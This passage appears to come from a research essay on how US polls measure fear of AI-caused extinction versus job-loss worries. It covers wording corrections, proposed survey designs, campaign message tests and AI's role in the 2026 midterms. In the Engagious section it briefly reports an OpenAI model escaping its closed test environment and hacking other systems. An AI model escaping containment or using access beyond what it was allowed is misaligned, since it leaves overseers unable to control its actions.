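The first term removes people who had only the economy in mind, and the second adds people who fear extinction but weren't counted as concerned. For Quinnipiac's 73%, suppose one in five of the concerned meant only economic collapse and 5% of the other 27% feared extinction. The first term is 0.73 × 0.8, or 58.4%, and the second is 0.27 × 0.05, or about 1.4%, for a total of about 60%. If half of the concerned meant only economic collapse, the total would be about 38%.

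| Share of the concerned who meant only economic collapse (*b*) | Fear extinction, if *m* is 5% | Fear extinction, if *m* is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 70% |
| 20% | 60% | 62% |
| 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 50% | 38% | 41% |

With *m* at 5%, Quinnipiac's figure would still be a majority unless more than a third of the concerned were thinking only of the economy. The value of *m* makes little difference here because it applies only to respondents who did not report concern, and there were few of them. It matters more when a poll finds less concern. With *b* at 20% and *m* at 15%, the two adjustments nearly cancel out, and YouGov's 45% becomes 44%.

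None of the surveys described so far measured *b*, so every row of the table is hypothetical. The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% gives a rough sense of how large *b* might be. If economic answers explained the entire gap and *m* was 5%, *b* would have to be about 40%. But 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", an option people seldom take over the telephone. Excluding them raises YouGov's figure to 55% and lowers the required *b* to about 27%.

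Even 27% is probably too high, because the Quinnipiac poll came later in the year, after the warnings about rogue agents, and its wording was more tentative. A person who doubts that AI "will cause" the end of the human race may still accept that it "could potentially" threaten survival, without thinking of the economy. The true value could be higher only if many of YouGov's respondents also had economic collapse in mind, but YouGov's question is hard to read that way.

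The formula also corrects for only one kind of misreading. The corrected total still includes people who pictured a terrible war with survivors, or who were reporting a vague unease about AI. It also rightly includes people who expect unemployment to lead to extinction. The formula might remove someone who feared that people would permanently lose power along with their jobs, although the researchers' definition of existential catastrophe covers that outcome.

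The correction changes trends less than it changes levels. If *b* and *m* stay the same, each one-point rise in concern means a rise of 1 − *b* − *m* points in fear of extinction. With *b* at 20% and *m* at 5%, a ten-point rise in concern would mean a 7.5-point rise in fear of extinction. But *b* may change. For example, a wave of layoffs blamed on AI could increase concern about "human survival" without making anyone more afraid of extinction.

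### Better ways to ask

Pollsters could measure *b* at modest cost. They might start with cognitive interviews, in which a researcher asks a few dozen people to answer a draft question and explain how they understood it. That sample is too small to establish how common each reading is, but it shows which readings exist before anyone pays for a national survey. Rethink Priorities began similar interpretive research in 2023, partly because it worried that closed questions were producing "pseudo-opinions", or answers about subjects people had never considered.

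A split-sample experiment could estimate how many people have economic harm in mind when they answer, and three groups would work better than the two suggested earlier. The first group would get Quinnipiac's wording. The second would get the same wording with an instruction not to count job losses or economic hardship, and the third would be asked about AI killing every human being. The drop from the first group to the second would be the best estimate of the economic answers. Any further drop in the third would come from people who had pictured some other disaster with survivors. Comparing only the first and third groups would not separate these people from those who had economic harm in mind.

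The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If 73% of the first group were concerned and *b* was 10%, about 620 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If *b* was 5%, each group would need about 2,400 people. Weighting would increase both numbers somewhat. An instruction that mentions job losses might bring them to mind, so researchers would want to test more than one version.

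YouGov ran a test like this in April 2023, though it asked about the proposed pause in AI development. A random third of the sample got only the question, another third read about the open letter first, and the last third read about both the letter and its critics. Support for a pause was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. With only about 330 people in each group, a difference of less than about seven points could easily be chance. The test ruled out a large effect of wording, but it could have missed an effect of five points, which is roughly what a small amount of blending might produce.

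Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In the survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), everyone read descriptions of two kinds of AI before answering. "Expert-level AI" could match skilled professionals across many tasks, while "Superhuman AI" would far exceed the best humans. These descriptions probably made the answers more consistent, but because everyone read them, there was no comparison group to show by how much.

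Bryson Gillette listed economic harm and extinction as separate items. In its survey, 61% of respondents considered mass unemployment a good reason not to develop Expert-level AI, and 66% considered potential extinction a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI. The five-point gap doesn't mean much because the items concerned different kinds of AI. All twelve risks scored between 59% and 66%, which suggests many people were expressing general disapproval. The questions also didn't measure how likely respondents thought each risk was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably consider it a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI.

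Among people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% considered extinction a good reason and 67% mass unemployment. Among low scorers, the figures were 48% and 53%. The groups therefore differed by 31 points on extinction but only 14 on unemployment. We would expect this if people need some idea of how AI could end humanity before they take it seriously, but already know what losing a job is like.

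Separate questions would work better if they had the same form. Pollsters could ask the same people, in random order and with the same answer choices, how likely AI is to cause an economic collapse within 30 years and how likely it is to kill every human being in that time. They should attach numbers to the answers, as Zhang and Dafoe did when they defined "somewhat likely" as a 60% to 80% chance, because a "moderate" risk of extinction could mean 1% to one person and 50% to another. They should also publish how many people gave each combination of answers, which readers can't work out from the two totals.

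The most direct way to find out what respondents have in mind is to ask them a follow-up question. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a small example from October 2025, in which the firm asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Overall, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Among those who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered its effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Job displacement was the social effect they mentioned most.

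Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. That conclusion is too strong, because people who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify their view. But the follow-up question revealed two groups with opposite opinions within an unremarkable total, and a follow-up to an extinction question could do the same.

The interviewer would need to ask the follow-up question immediately, before any question about jobs, and in neutral words such as "What were you picturing when you answered?" Two people could then independently sort the replies into categories such as everyone dying, a war with survivors, loss of control, economic collapse and nothing in particular. In a poll of 1,000 people, if 73% were concerned, about 730 would be asked the follow-up. If 10% of those described only economic collapse, the margin of error on that figure would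 be just over two percentage points.

Some people would invent a reason, so researchers should check the probe against the split-sample experiment. The two results would agree if 10% of concerned respondents described economic collapse in the probe and concern fell by about seven points when the wording excluded it.

### Reading a headline figure

Until pollsters do this, readers have to judge each figure by its wording. A few checks catch most of the problems.

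- Find the question and imagine someone who expects a long depression and no deaths. If that person could honestly say yes, the figure doesn't measure fear of extinction. The AI Policy Institute's 86% fails this test, and YouGov's 45% passes.

- See which answers the headline adds together. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counts everyone in the Politico poll who saw at least a moderate risk. Only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. Quinnipiac's 73% likewise falls to 38% if only the "very concerned" count.

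- Compare the headline's verb with the question's. Politico's respondents rated a risk, and a person can see a moderate risk without being afraid, let alone "terrified", as Landymore's headline has it.

- Look for examples inside the question. In Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the campaign group Demand Progress published, 63% said people could use AI in dangerous ways in the next few years. The question suggested weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. That percentage happens to match the Politico total, but a blackmailed user is a long way from the end of humanity.

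- Check for a time limit. Without one, people who expect extinction in ten years and people who think it possible in a thousand give the same answer.

- Compare a figure only with earlier answers to the same question. A move from YouGov's 45% in spring to Quinnipiac's 73% in September is mostly a change of pollster, wording and method, and nobody should report it as a 28-point rise in fear.

- If the wording leaves room for economic collapse, treat the figure as the top of a range. For Quinnipiac's 73%, a range of about 60% to 73% allows for up to one in five of the concerned having had only the economy in mind. That limit is a judgement, and a single well-designed follow-up question could replace it with a measurement.

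## Does worry about jobs become support for action against extinction risk?

What people mean by a threat to human survival affects what they want governments to do. Someone who fears unemployment may want job guarantees, cash payments or retraining, while someone who fears extinction may want governments to test AI models for dangerous abilities or halt the development of more powerful ones. A politician who reads Quinnipiac's 73% as a demand for safety tests could disappoint many voters if they were hoping for protection from layoffs.

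| Policy | Effect on job losses | Effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments or a jobs guarantee | Replaces lost income or work | None directly |
| Retraining | Helps if there are other jobs to move into | None directly |
| Ban on automating certain occupations | Protects people in those jobs | Small |
| Safety tests before release | Small, since a model can pass and still replace staff | Could keep a dangerous model off the market |
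| Halt to developing more capable AI | Limits losses to what existing AI can do | Could delay or prevent the danger, if other countries also stopped |

Of these, only a halt would clearly address both fears. Safety tests might even speed up job losses, because employers may be more willing to replace staff with a model that the government has approved.

### What people want, and what they fear

No published poll seems to have compared the policies favoured by people who fear only unemployment with those favoured by people who fear only extinction. The AP-NORC poll provides some indirect evidence. About eight in ten adults gave priority to protecting workers and about as many to human control of AI, so at least six in ten must have wanted both, and most people evidently don't see the two goals as alternatives.

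In Jain's poll for The Argument, an online magazine, voters said they would back large economic programmes, such as a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone), if AI caused some of the widespread problems people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, doubts that voters have thought this through, since a basic income could mean $15,000 or $50,000 each. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. This suggests that people want protection mainly where they can already see a threat.

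The poll also offers weak evidence about which fears make AI a voting issue. Roughly two-thirds of the few voters who put AI among their top two issues did not call extinction likely. Among all voters polled, those who called extinction likely were only slightly more inclined to prioritise AI than the rest, at about 7% against 5.5%. These shares come from rounded figures, and they don't show that the voters who prioritised AI without calling extinction likely were thinking of jobs.

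Comparing people who have only one of the two fears would need a large sample, because the fears so often occur together. Suppose 71% of people fear job losses, 58% fear for humankind and 51% fear both, as in the earlier example with correlated worries. In a poll of 3,000 people, about 600 would fear only job losses and 210 would fear only for humankind. The pollster could detect a gap of about eight points in the two groups' support for safety tests, but probably not a smaller one.

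### The Seismic message test

Some people who worry about extinction have concluded they should talk to the public about jobs instead. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations, argue that democracies won't regulate AI properly unless the public demands it. They consider the extinction risk real and want to mobilise people against it, so they tested which messages were most likely to get people to act.

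They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question, the respondent saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to.

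Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw 60 messages in all, counting repeats, so each of the 18 came up about three times. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

Unlike separate ratings, the method forces people to choose.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. The theme of a message mattered more than its style, though one message could distort a theme's average. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best about as often as worst.

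The abstract slightly overstates the result when it calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately, even though they also concern mass death. People may respond better to messages about catastrophe when they can picture how it would happen, although Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that international tensions raised the score.

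MaxDiff measures only relative strength. Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores across all 18 messages average about zero, and some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. A message about jobs would beat one about extinction if they would get 30% and 28% of people to sign a petition, but also if they would get 3% and 1%. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

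The test also didn't measure belief. Someone can think AI might kill everyone and still find a message about layoffs more likely to make them write to Congress, perhaps because they have some idea what Congress could do about layoffs. The low score for existential risk therefore isn't evidence that the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival were really thinking of jobs.

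In focus groups, however, participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often felt responsible for retraining or protecting their position themselves. This is hard to reconcile with messages about jobs ranking first, unless those messages were only the best of a weak set or people will act more readily for the country's workers than for themselves. The villagers of Marienthal also tended to cope privately, though they had far more reason to protest.

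### The case for campaigning on jobs

Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to make AI a higher political priority. Politicians who face complaints from parents, workers and others would have a reason to pass broad rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Those rules would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. They offer this as an analogy rather than a prediction, and say that campaigners would have to make the connection deliberately.

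They also suggest that talk of extinction fails to mobilise people because reminders of death make people defensive, few people intuitively understand exponential growth, and nobody has personally experienced an AI takeover. All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and the team acknowledges having no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that people can worry about jobs and extinction at once, so a campaign on jobs needn't reduce concern about extinction. It might also reach people who already see unemployment as part of a larger problem. In Seismic's focus groups, a segment of well-educated city dwellers who use AI heavily and worry about their own jobs described AI in the economy as part of a wider loss of control, which is close to the gradual disempowerment argument.

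The research firm Engagious tried to lead audiences from concern about jobs to concern about catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The script that worked best began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then covered a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked other systems, before turning to future catastrophe and regulation.

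Engagious had expected that mentioning current worries would make the script credible enough to persuade people about catastrophic risk. In the first round it didn't. The script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round the firm replaced the warnings with the escape, and many participants were horrified. The second script differed in other ways too, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the escape may not be the only reason for the change. Still, people who had just heard about job losses remained sceptical about catastrophe until they heard about the escape.

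In the first round, participants also supported all six of the policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If the same is true of the wider public, campaigners may be able to win safety rules without persuading anyone that AI could end humanity. But focus groups are too small to show that, and people often support a sensible-sounding rule until an opponent describes its drawbacks.

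### Could it win the wrong policies?

A campaign about jobs could succeed and still do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that their approach could stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots. Their worked example of a narrow harm leading to broad rules is teenage suicide after conversations with chatbots. The argument is fairly convincing in that case, because tests and audits are an obvious response to a product that harms its users, but they are not an obvious response to one that does somebody's job well. An angry public could get wage insurance and retraining centres while AI companies went on building more powerful models.

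Shakeel Hashim describes a similar problem in *AI populism's safety problem*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share out its economic gains and stop it raising electricity prices. Hashim thinks the bill is vague about safety, and he calls safety advocates a very junior partner in the coalition against AI. He cites Anton Leicht, who argues that labour and environmental groups have bigger constituencies and will get their way when the coalition has to choose.

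Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" to describe deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. Voters may understandably use the word the same way when they answer polls.

Allies can also disagree over what would help workers. Unions defend data centres, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, presumably because building them provides work. A union member worried about automation might therefore oppose the one measure in the table that would also slow the most dangerous AI.

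Hashim replies that the alternatives may be even less likely to work. He considers it optimistic, if not naive, to expect strong rules from experts and officials without a popular movement behind them. Joining a movement may be the only way to get worries about extinction heard, though he thinks this one seems to have shaky foundations. Whether joining is worthwhile for safety advocates depends on the policies. They would put effort into a retraining scheme and gain nothing from it, whereas liability for developers might please both sides.

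### Could it mislead people?

Someone who signs a petition about layoffs might feel used if they learned that its organisers mainly wanted to prevent human extinction. Engagious put jobs first in its list of opening topics, but none of the six policies it tested would directly protect anyone's job. People who notice this mismatch may trust the next warning less.

Campaigners can reply that they are not hiding anything. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, and the Engagious script later covers catastrophe and the rules meant to prevent it. A person can also sincerely worry about both dangers and start with the one the audience knows. That seems fair as long as campaigners say what each policy is for and support some policies that would help workers. Promising that safety tests will save jobs would be misleading.

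Established safety groups already face some distrust. Hashim quotes Faiz Shakir, a Sanders adviser, who accused them of "coziness" with AI development. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* opposes a bargain in which safety advocates would accept a federal law overriding state AI laws, partly because abandoning their allies would confirm the suspicion that they are conniving and close to the industry. By the same logic, safety advocates who campaign on jobs will have to keep working on jobs disputes, including those that have nothing to do with extinction.

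### What if employment holds up?

Concern about jobs may fade if the layoffs don't come. A campaign that had forecast mass unemployment would then look foolish, and people might dismiss its warnings about extinction too. Unlike forecasts of unemployment, those warnings can't be tested against monthly statistics.

So far, though, concern has risen while unemployment has stayed low, as the Pew and Quinnipiac trends show. Trippenbach and colleagues found people worried about their prospects when American unemployment was only 4.2%, and people in their focus groups often talked about respect and being replaceable. People can feel replaceable for years without losing a job. Laws can also stay in force after public concern fades, so a short period of intense concern might be enough.

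Jain expects opinion to move quickly in the other direction if AI's effects become visible. He compares AI to abortion. Ending the national right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it, but polls didn't show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans until it happened. By that reasoning, a wave of layoffs would change opinion far more than any advertisement. It would probably increase demand for income support first, because people would need money quickly.

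Campaigners could reduce the risk of being proved wrong by making weaker claims. "AI will change your job and nobody has asked you" remains true even at full employment, but "AI will take half of all jobs by 2030" could turn out to be false within four years.

### Job loss in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 were the first large test of AI as a campaign issue. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, came closest to the strategy Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability, while also proposing a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. He beat the Republican, Mike Rogers, but one Senate race can't show whether the message helped, particularly in such a good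 year for Democrats.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), by a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns used messages about technology. The most common theme linked the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption. The group searched for phrases like "data center", "big tech" and "kids online" but not for "jobs", so it would have missed advertisements purely about layoffs. At least one advertisement, in Montana, brought up extinction, and it featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano.

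Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, and Public First, which supports it, are the two largest networks of AI campaign groups. Curi reports that they spent more than $50 million through affiliated groups on advertisements that seldom mentioned AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, describes Public First's network as driven by the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but the network's arm for supporting Democrats is called Jobs and Democracy. Perhaps its founders had reached the same conclusion as Seismic about what appeals to voters.

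Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters could name any issue as the most important to their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy. But according to Gage, 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The exit poll asked about AI by name, and voters could consider it a major factor without considering it the most important issue.

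NBC's exit polls also found that voters were most concerned about economics (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Hashim and colleagues think AI mattered mainly by adding to broader worries about job loss, electricity bills and corruption. Blue Rose research quoted by Transformer similarly found that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat. If so, voters may not see much sense in being asked whether AI or the economy decided their vote.

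Analysts disagreed about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them at least partly to the party's use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, points to anger over data centres. Every candidate targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups that attacked politicians over AI, lost. Gage warns against reading too much into this, because most of those candidates were Republicans and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The clearest results came from local ballots, where voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures. But those votes were about nearby buildings, and residents might have been concerned about noise or water rather than jobs or human survival.

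Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that the election may decide AI policy even though most people didn't base their votes on AI. He expects the new Congress to pass tough safety standards early in 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, although President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for this outcome, and it would happen mainly because voters worried about the economy elected politicians who also want to regulate AI. Hashim's forecast doesn't include a jobs guarantee or a basic income.
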